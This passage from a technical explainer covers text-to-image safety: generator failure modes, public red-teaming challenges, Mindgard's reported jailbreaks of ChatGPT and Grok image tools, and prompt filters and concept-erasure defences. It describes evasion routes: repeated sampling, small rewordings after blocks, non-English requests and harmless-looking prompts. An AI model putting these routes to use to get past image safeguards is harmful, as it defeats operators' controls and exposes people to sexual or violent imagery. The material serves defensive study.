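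In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (NeurIPS 2023), Du, Li and colleagues searched for small changes to a prompt that make the requested object vanish or blend with something else, even though the prompt still names it. With white-box access to Stable Diffusion, they succeeded for 91% of short prompts and 81% of long ones, as judged by CLIP. Those rates come from a deliberate search for bad cases, so they don't apply to ordinary use. The explanation of the failures is the more lasting result, because ordinary wording can also cause them.

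Some objects take shape faster than others. Du and colleagues measured this with structural similarity (SSIM), a score of how alike two pictures are. If xₜ is the picture with *t* steps still to go and x₀ is the finished one, the generation speed is

v(t) = s(t) − s(t + 1), where s(t) = SSIM(xₜ, x₀)

In 1,000 images of various kinds of object, some objects were close to their final form early in the generation process, while others kept changing until late. When a prompt names two objects, the one whose outline forms sooner tends to take up the space, and the other may never appear. In one example, a peafowl (a peacock or peahen) displaced a mountain.

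Du and colleagues then encoded "a photo of a mountain" and "a photo of a peafowl" separately and joined the two embeddings. Hardly any mountain appeared in the resulting picture either. This suggests that the generator is the cause, since the text encoder had no chance to mix up the two nouns. The result isn't conclusive, because joined embeddings are a kind of input the network did not see in training.

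When a prompt names two objects with similar outlines, the generator can merge them. A prompt for a silver salmon and a feather produced a feather in the shape of a salmon. To test whether the shared outline was responsible, Du and colleagues ran the first few steps of image generation with a prompt for the salmon alone, then switched to a prompt for the feather. The result closely resembled the picture from the joint prompt. When they switched to a prompt for a magician, no magician appeared, which suggests that the early steps had already fixed a layout that suited a feather but not a person.

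The remaining pattern involves words with two meanings. The prompt "A photo of a bat" usually produced the animal, but adding a ball to the prompt replaced the animal with a baseball bat. A heat map of the attention weights confirmed that the baseball bat in the picture came from the word "bat". Whether this counts as an error is debatable, since many people would read the longer prompt the same way. It still matters for safeguards, because adding a word that is harmless by itself can change what another word makes the generator draw.

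### Do newer models still make these mistakes?

Image generators make attribute-binding errors, though the best ones make them much less often. *WeGenBench* (June 2026), a benchmark, gives OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 a score of 0.97 for attribute binding, Seedream-4.5 0.95, Z-Image-Turbo 0.90 and GLM-Image 0.87. One test prompt asked for a concrete sneaker beside a neon-orange one made of yarn. GPT-Image-2 and HunyuanImage kept the materials apart, while Z-Image-Turbo and GLM-Image mixed them.

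Unusual combinations remain difficult for image generators. *TexTailor* (2026), which proposes a method for making generators follow prompts more closely, shows that the unmodified Qwen Image model fails on "a blue cloud and a white sky". The prompt reverses the colours usually seen in photographs, so it conflicts with the training data. Stable Diffusion 3.5 still sometimes confuses colours and objects even with the proposed method. These are selected examples and don't show how often either model fails.

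Average scores can hide such weaknesses. *FineGRAIN* (2025) lists colour, shape and texture binding as separate failure modes and tests colour with prompts such as a miniature red sheep driving a white car. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) notes that model rankings can change substantially with the prompt category. It also notes that *FineGRAIN* covers open research models, so the results may not carry over to commercial products.

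Prompts with several requirements are harder still. If a model gets counting, negation and position each right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right 73% of the time (0.9³). Vatsa and colleagues describe a much steeper drop, which they attribute to interference between the tasks. They also conclude that scaling up the models won't solve the problem on its own.

Benchmarks that score finished pictures can show that an old failure persists, but not that it has the same cause. Some newer generators have a different architecture from the Stable Diffusion of 2023, so Du and colleagues' explanation in terms of generation speed may not apply to them.

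### One prompt, many pictures

Because the starting noise is random, repeating a prompt raises the chance of a forbidden picture. Suppose each picture breaks the rules with probability *q*. The chance that one picture is clean is 1 − q, and the chance that *k* independent pictures are all clean is (1 − q)ᵏ. The chance of at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Number of pictures | Chance of a violation if q = 2% | Chance of a violation if q = 0.2% |
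|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 10% | 1% |
| 12 | 22% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |

The right-hand column shows the effect if the operator added an image check that catches nine out of ten violations. The check helps a lot, but someone willing to make 500 pictures instead of 50 is back to about a 63% chance of success. The check may also miss the same kind of picture every time, in which case the attempts are no longer independent and the formula doesn't apply.

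The formula applies to a single prompt, so using an average over many prompts can be misleading. If one prompt in fifty always leads to a violation and the other 49 never do, the average rate is 2%. The formula then gives a 64% chance of at least one violation in fifty tries, but repeating a randomly chosen prompt fifty times still gives only a 2% chance. Real prompts lie somewhere between this case and one where every prompt has the same violation rate.

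For testers, five clean pictures in a row are weak evidence that a prompt is safe. A prompt with a 45% chance of a violation per picture still produces five clean ones about 5% of the time, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. Violations also occur without anyone trying to cause them. At a rate of one per 100,000 pictures, a service that makes a million pictures a day should expect ten violations a day.

### What the public found in Adversarial Nibbler

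Google, the benchmarking consortium MLCommons and several universities set up Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find implicitly adversarial prompts. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round, which ran from July to October 2023. Participants typed a prompt and received up to 12 pictures from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without the models' names. They could submit any harmful picture they found, along with its prompt.

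Participants then answered four questions by naming the strategy behind the prompt, rewriting the prompt to describe the harm openly, classifying the harm and identifying any social group it targeted. The rewriting gives researchers a harmless-looking text and an explicit one for the same picture, which is one reason the challenge could serve as a model for joint work between language and vision researchers.

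Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted a total of 1,518 prompt-image pairs. Five raters from a pool of 14 professionals judged each pair. Participants earned 0.2 points for each rater who found the prompt safe and the image unsafe, and a multiplier rewarded variety. The organisers also kept the unsuccessful attempts but labelled them only with automatic classifiers. One participant accounted for about 37% of the submissions, so Quaye and colleagues analysed only a random sample of that person's entries.

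Raters and participants largely agreed about sexual content but not about stereotypes. Participants marked 821 pictures as sexually explicit, and at least three of the five raters applied that label to 769. For violence, the figures were 322 and 214, and for stereotypes and bias, 407 and 3. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds strongly influence what they recognise as a stereotype. The raters were probably less diverse than the participants, so the low count doesn't show that the stereotypes were absent.

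The comparison with automatic classifiers used five for prompts and seven for pictures. A prompt or picture counted as unsafe if at least one classifier flagged it.

| | Prompts | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Raters: unsafe, classifiers: safe | 32.8% | 9.9% |
| Raters: safe, classifiers: unsafe | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Total disagreement | 41.4% | 13.6% |

These figures imply that the classifiers missed about 69% of the prompts but only 14% of the pictures that the raters considered unsafe. Part of the gap comes from the counting rule, which treated an item as unsafe unless at least three raters called it safe, so prompts that left the raters unsure counted as unsafe. The raters also tended to recognise what a participant was hinting at, whereas the classifiers relied on the literal wording. When the raters but not the classifiers marked a prompt as unsafe, the picture was unsafe 87% of the time.

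Many submissions were thus less innocent than the challenge intended. The published breakdown implies that only about 31% of the pairs combined a prompt that most raters called safe with a picture that they did not. Still, in those roughly 470 cases, even a careful human reader would have let the prompt through.

Quaye and colleagues also looked for words that went with particular harms. They used normalised pointwise mutual information, which for a word *w* and a harm *h* is

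log( Pr(w, h) / (Pr(w) · Pr(h)) ) / ( −log Pr(w, h) )

If a word occurs in 10% of the prompts and a harm in 20% of the pictures, they would occur together by chance in 2% of the pairs. If they occur together in 6%, the ratio inside the first logarithm is 3 and the score is 0.39. For sexual images, many of the top words were ordinary art vocabulary with no sexual meaning, such as "digital", "light" and "render". They may be associated with sexual images because polished digital art on the internet often shows nudity. Names of nationalities ranked high for stereotypes.

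The scores cover only submitted pairs, nearly all of which someone considered harmful. They show that "render" was more strongly associated with sexual images than with violent ones, but not that the word is risky in everyday use. A prompt check that blocked such words would reject a great many legitimate requests.

### Safe prompts, unsafe pictures: the ART tests

Volunteers are slow, and the work can distress them. *ART* (2024), another NeurIPS paper, automates the search for safe prompts that lead to unsafe images. It covers seven categories of harm, including violence, hate and self-harm, with 255 prompts per category for each of three models. To count as safe, a prompt had to pass four text classifiers. The model then made five images from it, each with different starting noise, and the prompt counted as a success if any of six image classifiers flagged at least one image.

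The success rate was 56.25% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57.87% for version 2.1 and 63.31% for Stable Diffusion XL. For at least version 1.5, the denominator includes prompts that the text classifiers had rejected. Without them, the average rises to about 64%. The researchers ran the generators without concept erasure or safety filters, so these rates apply to bare models rather than complete products. The generators still produced unsafe pictures with a standard negative prompt, which was meant to improve picture quality but happened to include "horror" and "disgusting".

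*ART* presents the test as protection for benign users, but its prompts came from a system set up to produce harmful pictures. Its baseline, which used ordinary photo captions, is a better guide to what such users encounter. Of the 248 captions that passed the text classifiers, 16 (6.45%) led to at least one flagged picture. The six image classifiers raised 24 flags on the 1,240 pictures generated from those 248 captions, so between 1.3% and 1.9% of the pictures were flagged. Even that may overstate the share of harmful pictures, since *ART* attributes the result mainly to classifiers that are sensitive to anything negative in a picture.

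The number of violations found depends greatly on the classifier. For the violence prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, one classifier flagged 400 of 1,185 pictures, while Stable Diffusion's own safety filter flagged 24. The pictures counted as successes for violence and illegal activity often showed guns, wars or ruins, which many operators would allow in a history lesson or a game design. The 56% to 63% therefore measures how often at least one of six classifiers flagged a picture, and an operator with narrower rules would find fewer violations.

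*ART* attributes Stable Diffusion XL's higher rate to its larger network, which it says brings more creativity and more risk. But the three models also differ in their training data and usual picture size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of network size. The result for Stable Diffusion 2.1 is more informative, because safe prompts still led to sexual pictures even though its developers had filtered sexual images out of the training data. Case studies with DALL-E 3 and Midjourney also produced unsafe images, despite the checks in those products.

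### An instruction that named nothing harmful

In June 2026, Mindgard, a British AI security company, showed that the problem also affected ChatGPT, a leading commercial product. According to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), which draws on reporting by the BBC, Mindgard's researchers slightly altered a popular prompt that normally gives funny results. The altered prompt didn't specify a subject, yet ChatGPT generated a range of gory and sexualised scenes.

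Mindgard alerted OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but the researchers easily got round the block. After the BBC contacted the company, OpenAI said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt and that it combines automated systems with human review. The researchers found that further small changes to the prompt still worked. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is also working on having ChatGPT ask the user for missing input instead of generating a picture without it. This is more promising than blocking particular wordings, because it reduces how much the system has to invent.

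It is unclear which part of ChatGPT supplied the violence. Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the problem, thinks the pictures reflect the training data. That is consistent with how a generator fills in details a prompt leaves out, but a language model may also have invented the scene when rewriting the request for the generator. If so, a check on the rewritten request could have caught it. According to the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, a later version of the image product, OpenAI uses special safety prompts to block potentially violating requests before generation begins. How well that works on an instruction like Mindgard's depends on whether this step checks only the user's words or also the scene the system is about to draw.

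A month later, Mindgard reported that the same technique worked on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describes a video of the researchers succeeding, but when Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually produce forbidden content. Both accounts could be true. For example, if each attempt had a 2% chance of success, ten attempts in a row would all fail 82% of the time. Neither side gave a success rate, so it is unclear how many attempts a user would need.

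## Checking the prompt before generation

Most prompt checks calculate a score for how likely a prompt is to break the operator's rules, and block the prompt if the score is above a threshold. Some calculate the score from the prompt's words, and others from the embedding that the generator will use.

### True positives, false positives and base rates

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of rule-breaking prompts that a check blocks. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of allowed prompts that it blocks, so it measures over-refusal. Lowering the blocking threshold raises both rates, so neither is informative without the other.

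AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen rule-breaking prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen allowed one. Suppose two rule-breaking prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two allowed ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The rule-breaking prompt has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. FPR@TPR95 describes a single point on the curve, the FPR at the threshold where the check catches 95% of violations.

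A check with a low FPR can still block many allowed requests, because most requests are allowed. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1% violate its rules, and its check has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. The check stops 9,500 of the 10,000 violations and blocks 49,500 of the 990,000 allowed requests. Only 16% of the blocked requests broke the rules. The FPR would have to fall to just under 1% for that share to reach half. Test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of violations than real traffic, so a check's blocks can be far more accurate in testing than in service.

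### Word lists

The simplest check uses a list of forbidden words and blocks any prompt that contains one. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Midjourney uses such a list. If an operator forbids pictures of bicycles, a list containing "bicycle" misses "two-wheeler" and blocks "a bicycle pump on a white background".

Liu and colleagues tested how well a word list identifies unsafe prompts when the wording changes. Half of their test prompts were safe, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The list classified 80.5% of prompts correctly when the unsafe ones contained a listed word, 54.9% when a synonym replaced the word, and 58.7% when adversarial text replaced it.

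### Text classifiers

A text classifier takes the whole prompt and outputs the probability that the prompt is unsafe, sometimes separately for each category of harm. It learns from prompts that people or other models have labelled, so it can use context and recognise synonyms. But it only learns the categories in its labels, so an operator who adds a rule has to collect new examples and retrain it.

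Prompt checks can also fail on unfamiliar wording. In *GuardT2I*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's moderation service on several sets of adversarial prompts. Its AUROC was 98.5% on one set and 73.0% on another, even though both were generated by software. *AEIOU* (2024) notes that a check that withstands one family of attacks may not withstand prompts produced by a different mechanism.

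### Latent Guard: comparing the embedding with a list of concepts

Latent Guard still checks prompts against a list, but it compares meanings instead of spellings. It takes the prompt's embedding from the generator's own text encoder, along with the embeddings of the forbidden concepts. A small trained cross-attention layer, with the concept as the query and the prompt's tokens as the keys and values, gives more weight to the tokens related to the concept. For the prompt "a man rides a bicycle" and the concept "bicycle", the last word should get most of the weight.

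For each concept *k*, the layer produces a vector h(k) for the concept and a vector h(p, k) for the prompt as it relates to that concept. Latent Guard blocks the prompt if

min over k of D( h(k), h(p, k) ) < γ

where D is cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) and γ is the threshold. One close match is enough for a block. The operator can add or remove concepts without retraining.

To train the layer, Liu and colleagues had a language model write unsafe prompts around 578 concepts, then rewrite each one with the unsafe concept removed and the rest unchanged. For the bicycle, a matching safe prompt could be "a man rides a horse". Training pulls the unsafe prompt's vector towards the concept and pushes the safe one away. Without the safe prompts, AUROC on synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607, because the layer no longer had to separate the concept from the rest of the prompt.

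Latent Guard correctly classified 86.8% of prompts in tests with the listed word, 82.8% in tests with synonyms and 82.9% in tests with adversarial text. Results were nearly the same for 145 concepts absent from its training data. A language model with 7 billion parameters did better on the adversarial prompts, at 86.7%, but took 0.38 seconds per prompt, compared with about a millisecond for Latent Guard's added layer.

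Latent Guard still depends on its list of concepts. When Liu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the concepts, accuracy on an outside collection of prompts fell from 79.4% to 54.8%. Later tests by developers of competing methods were less favourable. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) reports that Latent Guard's average accuracy on ordinary unsafe prompts was about 56%. Developers of competing methods have little reason to choose the best list and threshold for Latent Guard, but an operator might not find them either.

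### GuardT2I: translating the embedding back into text

GuardT2I also starts from the generator's embedding, but turns it back into a sentence. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 10 million image captions. They ran each caption through the generator's text encoder and trained the model to recover the caption from the resulting embedding *c*. The loss is

L = −Σₜ log p( yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, c )

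where yₜ is the caption's token at position *t*. The loss is low when the model gives each correct token a high probability. Yang and colleagues left sexual captions in the training data so that the model could name such content when an embedding called for it.

GuardT2I then searches the recovered sentence for 25 forbidden words and measures its similarity to the original prompt. In the published examples, harmless prompts had similarities of 0.90 to 1.00 and adversarial ones 0.01 to 0.37. A human moderator can also read the recovered sentence to see why the prompt was blocked.

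GuardT2I's average AUROC across six sets of adversarial prompts was 96.8%, compared with 91.5% for OpenAI's moderation service. (The running text gives 98.4%, which is the result for one set.) Its FPR@TPR95 ranged from 0.35% to 41.7% and averaged 19.3%, compared with an average of 27.6% for OpenAI's service. At that average rate, GuardT2I would block about 190,700 allowed requests on the service with a million prompts. It would therefore need a stricter criterion for blocking, and would then miss more violations.

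Yang and colleagues also tested attackers with full knowledge of GuardT2I. As the attackers put more effort into deceiving the check, more of their prompts got past it, but fewer of those produced forbidden pictures. At the attackers' best setting, 62% of prompts passed and 26% of those led to a forbidden picture, for an overall success rate of 16%. Doubling the number of search steps raised the highest rate to 24%. The test used only 100 prompts and counted only the forbidden pictures that Stable Diffusion's own safety filter caught.

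Most of GuardT2I's detection comes from the mismatch between the two texts. On four of the sets, the word search alone had an average AUROC of 59.7%, while the similarity test alone reached 94.6%. The similarity test suits garbled prompts, but an openly forbidden request should come back almost unchanged, which leaves only the search for the 25 words to catch it. Yang and colleagues report that a prompt for fake news imagery of Donald Trump passed. An implicitly adversarial prompt is even harder to catch, because its wording and embedding can match perfectly and contain nothing forbidden.

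### POSI: rewriting the request

A safeguard can also rewrite a risky prompt instead of blocking it. *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents POSI, a language model that rewrites the user's prompt into a safer version for the generator. Once trained, POSI needs no access to the generator's internals.

Wu and colleagues first had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 3,390 unsafe prompts and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the pairs. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on the pictures. If *x* is the original prompt, *x′* the rewritten one and *i* a picture made from *x′*, the reward is

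R = E[ 5 − 5·f(i) ] + E[ min(0.31, CLIP(x′, i)) ] − β · log( π(x′|x) / π₀(x′|x) )

Here f(i) is an image classifier's confidence that the picture is inappropriate, CLIP(x′, i) is the similarity between the rewritten prompt and the picture, and E is the average over pictures. π(x′|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the rewrite, and π₀(x′|x) is the probability it assigned before this stage. The last term, with weight β, discourages the model from producing meaningless prompts that score well.

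Safety dominates this reward. If f(i) falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the first term rises by 2, while the second can never exceed 0.31. The second term compares the picture with the rewritten prompt, not the user's original. Wu and colleagues chose this comparison to keep training stable and because early rewrites stay close to the original, but it allows a rewrite to drop part of the request without directly reducing the reward.

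With Stable Diffusion 1.4, POSI reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 49% to 24% on I2P, a widely used collection of prompts that tend to produce such pictures. On a set of template prompts, the share fell from 72% to 26%. Training on rewritten text alone had only brought the I2P figure down to 38%, so training with pictures as well improved the rewriter further. When measured with a classifier not used in training, the I2P share fell by a similar proportion, from 25% to 13%. Wu and colleagues also rewrote 20 prompts that both DALL-E 3 and Midjourney had refused. DALL-E 3 then accepted 18 of them and Midjourney accepted 19, although acceptance by a filter is weak evidence that the pictures were safe.

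With POSI, a quarter of the pictures are still inappropriate, which is too many for it to work alone. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) adds a vision-language model that inspects the latest picture and revises the prompt again if the picture is unsafe or departs from the user's intent. Whenever the first attempt fails, this method must generate at least one extra picture. *SafeGuider* (2025) likewise aims to produce a safe, meaningful picture from an unsafe prompt instead of a black image. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) approximates POSI with GPT-4o-mini and instructs the model to return harmless prompts unchanged, character for character. Without such an instruction, any rewriter could alter the requests of users who had done nothing wrong.

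### Refusal by a language model

A general language model can judge a request against the operator's rules, written in ordinary language. *ProGuard* (2025) describes one that handles text and images. Given a request and a written list of harm categories, it decides whether the request is safe and, if not, assigns it a category, naming a new one if none on the list fits. An operator can therefore change the rules by editing text. The model can also draw on much wider knowledge than a small classifier, for instance to recognise a public figure from a description.

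A language model that checks a prompt judges its wording, and that judgment may not match how the generator's encoder represents a garbled prompt. Language models also vary in how readily they refuse, and a broadly worded rule can make them refuse many prompts.

### How the checks compare

*JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, ICCV 2025) compared twelve set-ups on the same 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, 3,750 prompts that human annotators had confirmed as harmful, and 2,000 adversarial prompts. The last two columns below apply the measured rates to the service with a million prompts, 1% of which violate the rules.

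| Check | TPR | FPR | Violations stopped | Allowed requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 15.6% | 1.6% | 1,600 | 15,300 |
| DistilBERT classifier | 63.5% | 2.2% | 6,300 | 22,000 |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 83.5% | 14.6% | 8,300 | 144,700 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 43.8% | 0.14% | 4,400 | 1,400 |
| Google's moderation service | 75.9% | 9.6% | 7,600 | 95,300 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% | 8,400 | 136,200 |
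| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 76.6% | 6.7% | 7,700 | 66,100 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% | 9,100 | 542,600 |
| GPT-4o with examples | 86.7% | 28.7% | 8,700 | 284,000 |

GPT-4o caught the most violations but would have blocked more than half of legitimate users. Showing it a few sample prompts with the right answers roughly halved its FPR and slightly reduced detection. The smaller GPT-4o-mini had a far lower FPR than GPT-4o both with and without the samples, so a larger model is not necessarily a better check. Both models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may balance detection and false positives better. The word list's main fault was that it missed violations. Jin and colleagues also criticise it for false positives, but its FPR was among the lower ones.

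OpenAI's moderation service had the highest AUROC, 0.933, although it missed more than half of the violations. Its scores ranked the prompts well, but its threshold for flagging them was high, so an operator with access to the scores could catch more violations by lowering it. Llama Guard 3, a safety model, flagged nothing, probably because of its threshold or set-up, since its AUROC of 0.66 suggests that its scores partly separated violations from safe prompts.

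Coverage also differed by subject. OpenAI's service caught 70% of sexual prompts, 16% of prompts for political content or disinformation, and 5% of prompts that infringed copyright. Yang and colleagues list the service's categories as sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, so it had none for copyright or disinformation. It did have a category for harassment, but caught only 3.5% of those prompts, its lowest rate for any subject. GPT-4o-mini caught 56% of the copyright prompts. It caught 98.5% of the adversarial prompts that contained nonsense words and 87.9% of the versions without them, but all the adversarial prompts came from one method.

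Jin and colleagues also had people relabel I2P and found that more than a third of its prompts were harmless or irrelevant to image safety. This may partly explain GuardT2I's high FPR@TPR95 of 35% on I2P, because a check that catches 95% of the collection has to block many prompts that look like ordinary ones.

### Uneven coverage across languages

A word list covers only the languages its developers included, and it must also contain each word's inflected forms. Classifiers and language models are likely to miss more harmful prompts in languages that are scarce in their training data. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is less exposed to this problem because its text encoder, CLIP, learned mainly from English captions and so handles prompts in other languages poorly. But if a product uses a language model to rewrite requests, the generator can receive a fluent English version of a prompt that the check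 could barely interpret.

Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* describes a study of political imagery in which commercial tools blocked every plain English request but were much weaker at blocking requests in other languages. Those requests were also worded differently, so language may not account for the whole gap.

An overall TPR can conceal this weakness. If a check catches 95% of violations in English and 50% in another language, and a tenth of the violations are in the other language, its overall TPR is 90.5%. But users can choose their language, so 50% is a better estimate of the detection rate a determined user would face. Translating every prompt into English before the check narrows the gap only to the extent that the translation preserves the meaning.

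### What the generator will add

Even a perfect interpretation of the prompt cannot determine which picture the generator will draw, because the picture also depends on the random starting noise. Let *q* be the probability that a given prompt leads to a forbidden picture. For the birthday party in the earlier example, where the operator forbids alcohol, *q* is 10%. Passing that prompt lets through a forbidden picture 10% of the time, and blocking it refuses a harmless picture 90% of the time. Even when *q* is known exactly, any decision based on the prompt alone has an error rate of at least the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*.

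The way researchers label their test prompts therefore matters. In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025), a vision-language model labeled the picture generated from each adversarial prompt. Against those labels, a text classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.60 out of 1 on three sets of prompts, and Latent Guard scored between 0.35 and 0.38. Wukong's own detector, which uses the early denoising steps, scored between 0.83 and 0.92. Some of the gap may be due to prompts that requested something forbidden but produced a harmless picture, which a prompt check cannot predict.

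Several recent defences check for unsafe content after generation has begun. *Seeing It Before It Happens* classifies the noise that the network predicts and reports an average false positive rate of 7.2% at a 95% true positive rate on adversarial prompts for sexual content. *InGuard* (2026) grades the prompt's embedding, modifies it if it looks risky, and then checks an estimate of the finished latent grid partway through generation. Its developers report a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% on five open models, using their own benchmark of 10,000 prompts. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) examines the generator's response to the prompt in the first sampling steps, without decoding a picture. It cuts generation time by more than 60% for the requests it stops.

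## Removing unwanted content from the model itself

If a generator can't draw forbidden content, prompts that get past the prompt check matter much less. Developers have tried to prevent a model from drawing such content by leaving it out of the training data, editing the trained model, and steering the model away from it during generation. All three methods change G in the failure condition, so they can also help with implicitly adversarial prompts, which contain nothing for a prompt check to detect.

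### Filtering the training data

A developer can run a classifier over the training pictures and drop the ones it flags. In terms of the denoising loss, this means

L = E[ k(z₀) · ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, c, t)‖² ]

where k(z₀) is 0 for a dropped picture and 1 for the rest. The zeros remove the concept, because the network never practises on those pictures. The ones protect everything else, because the network learns from the remaining pictures exactly as before.

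The first versions of Stable Diffusion had no such filter. According to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022), the model was trained on 2.32 billion captioned pictures from a collection whose creators had labelled potentially inappropriate images but left them in. The model learned the collection's associations. When Schramowski and colleagues gave it a short, neutral phrase about people from each of 50 countries, 35% of the pictures on average showed nudity, and for Japan the share was over 75%.

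A filter has to be very accurate at this scale. If 1% of 2.32 billion pictures are sexual and the filter catches 95% of them, more than a million remain. A stricter rule also removes more legitimate material. The developers of GLIDE, an early OpenAI generator, removed every picture with people in it, according to *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

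Chen and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had filtered its training data, on 5,637 prompts that tend to produce unsafe images. It produced only 2.2% fewer unsafe images than version 1.4, and 14% more on one of the four prompt collections. The filter was aimed at sexual images, so violence and horror are not a fair test of it, but even the number of nude images fell by only 3.9%. Other differences between the two versions, including their text encoders, may hide some of the filter's effect.

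Filtering can also have side effects. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) cites cases where removing one kind of undesired content exposed another or introduced new biases. If an operator adds a rule after training, the developers have to retrain the model, which is why most research has gone into changing existing models.

### ESD: fine-tuning against a concept

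Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced a method known as ESD, for Erased Stable Diffusion. It needs the name of the concept but no pictures of it. The developer makes a copy of the model to train and keeps the original frozen as a teacher. At each training step, the frozen model estimates the noise in a partly noisy grid twice, once with the concept's embedding *c* and once with the empty prompt ∅. The software combines the two estimates into a target that points away from the concept, then adjusts the copy to produce that target when it receives *c*. The loss is

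L = E ‖ ε̂_θ(zₜ, c, t) − [ ε̂₀(zₜ, ∅, t) − η · ( ε̂₀(zₜ, c, t) − ε̂₀(zₜ, ∅, t) ) ] ‖²

where ε̂_θ is the copy's estimate, ε̂₀ the frozen model's, and η the strength of the push. (The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) prints the copy's estimate without *c*, but *FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes it as conditioned on the concept, and the method would make little sense otherwise.)

In the earlier example, the estimate for one number in the grid is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. If the prompt is "bicycle" and η = 1, the target is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. If the estimate for the empty prompt stays at 0.20, guidance at 7.5 now gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (−0.10) = −0.55, where the original model gave 0.95, so the word "bicycle" steers the image away from bicycles.

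The term with η removes the concept, but no term protects anything else. *CRCE* (2025) names this as ESD's main limitation, since the training ignores both related and unrelated concepts. The only protection comes from the choice of weights to train. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which suits concepts tied to particular words, such as an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers and is meant for content like nudity that can appear without being named. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) warns of significant damage to other concepts from ESD-u, whereas Chen and colleagues measured better image quality with ESD-u than with ESD-x.

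### UCE: solving for new cross-attention weights

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the method of Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, involves no training. In each cross-attention layer, one matrix of weights turns the text embeddings into keys and another turns them into values. UCE replaces each matrix W₀ with the matrix W that minimises

Σᵢ ‖W cᵢ − W₀ cᵢ*‖² + Σⱼ ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖²

The first sum removes. It runs over the concepts to erase and asks that each embedding cᵢ produce what the old matrix produced for a substitute cᵢ*. The substitute for an artist's name might be "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt. The second sum protects. It runs over a list of concepts to preserve and asks that their keys and values stay the same. A formula gives the best W directly:

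W = ( Σᵢ W₀ cᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ W₀ cⱼ cⱼᵀ ) · ( Σᵢ cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ cⱼ cⱼᵀ )⁻¹

The edit takes less than a minute, but the second sum protects only what is on the list. Suppose an encoder with two numbers per text gives "bicycle" the embedding (1, 0), "motorbike" (0.8, 0.6) and "door" (0, 1), and the old matrix leaves all embeddings unchanged. The developer maps "bicycle" to (0, 0) and lists "motorbike" as preserved. The formula then gives a matrix with rows (0, 1.33) and (0, 1), which sends "bicycle" to (0, 0) and leaves "motorbike" at (0.8, 0.6). But "door", which nobody listed, moves to (1.33, 1), so a request for a door is now partly a request for something like a bicycle. The same problem occurs with real embeddings, although their hundreds of numbers leave more room to satisfy every requirement.

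An earlier method called TIME instead used the penalty λ‖W − W₀‖², which discourages every change to the matrix equally. *Empty SPACE* (2026) gives a version of UCE with a third term that helps to preserve other concepts and guarantees that the inverse in the formula exists. Without that term, the inverse may not exist when the two lists contain only a few concepts.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues tested how many artists UCE can erase at once from a list of 1,000 while preserving the rest. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower for better images. The FID rose from 14.5 for the original model to 15.1 after 100 erasures and 72.4 after 500, where the match between prompts and pictures also fell sharply. Erasing more artists left fewer to preserve, so the test doesn't show how much of the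 damage came from more erasing and how much from less preservation.

UCE should be easier to apply to newer generators than many other methods. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), it works in any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. MACE combines a closed-form edit with a small trained module for each concept. It depends on the denoising schedule and doesn't apply to generators that produce a picture piece by piece, as a language model produces text.

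### Safe Latent Diffusion: steering away from a concept

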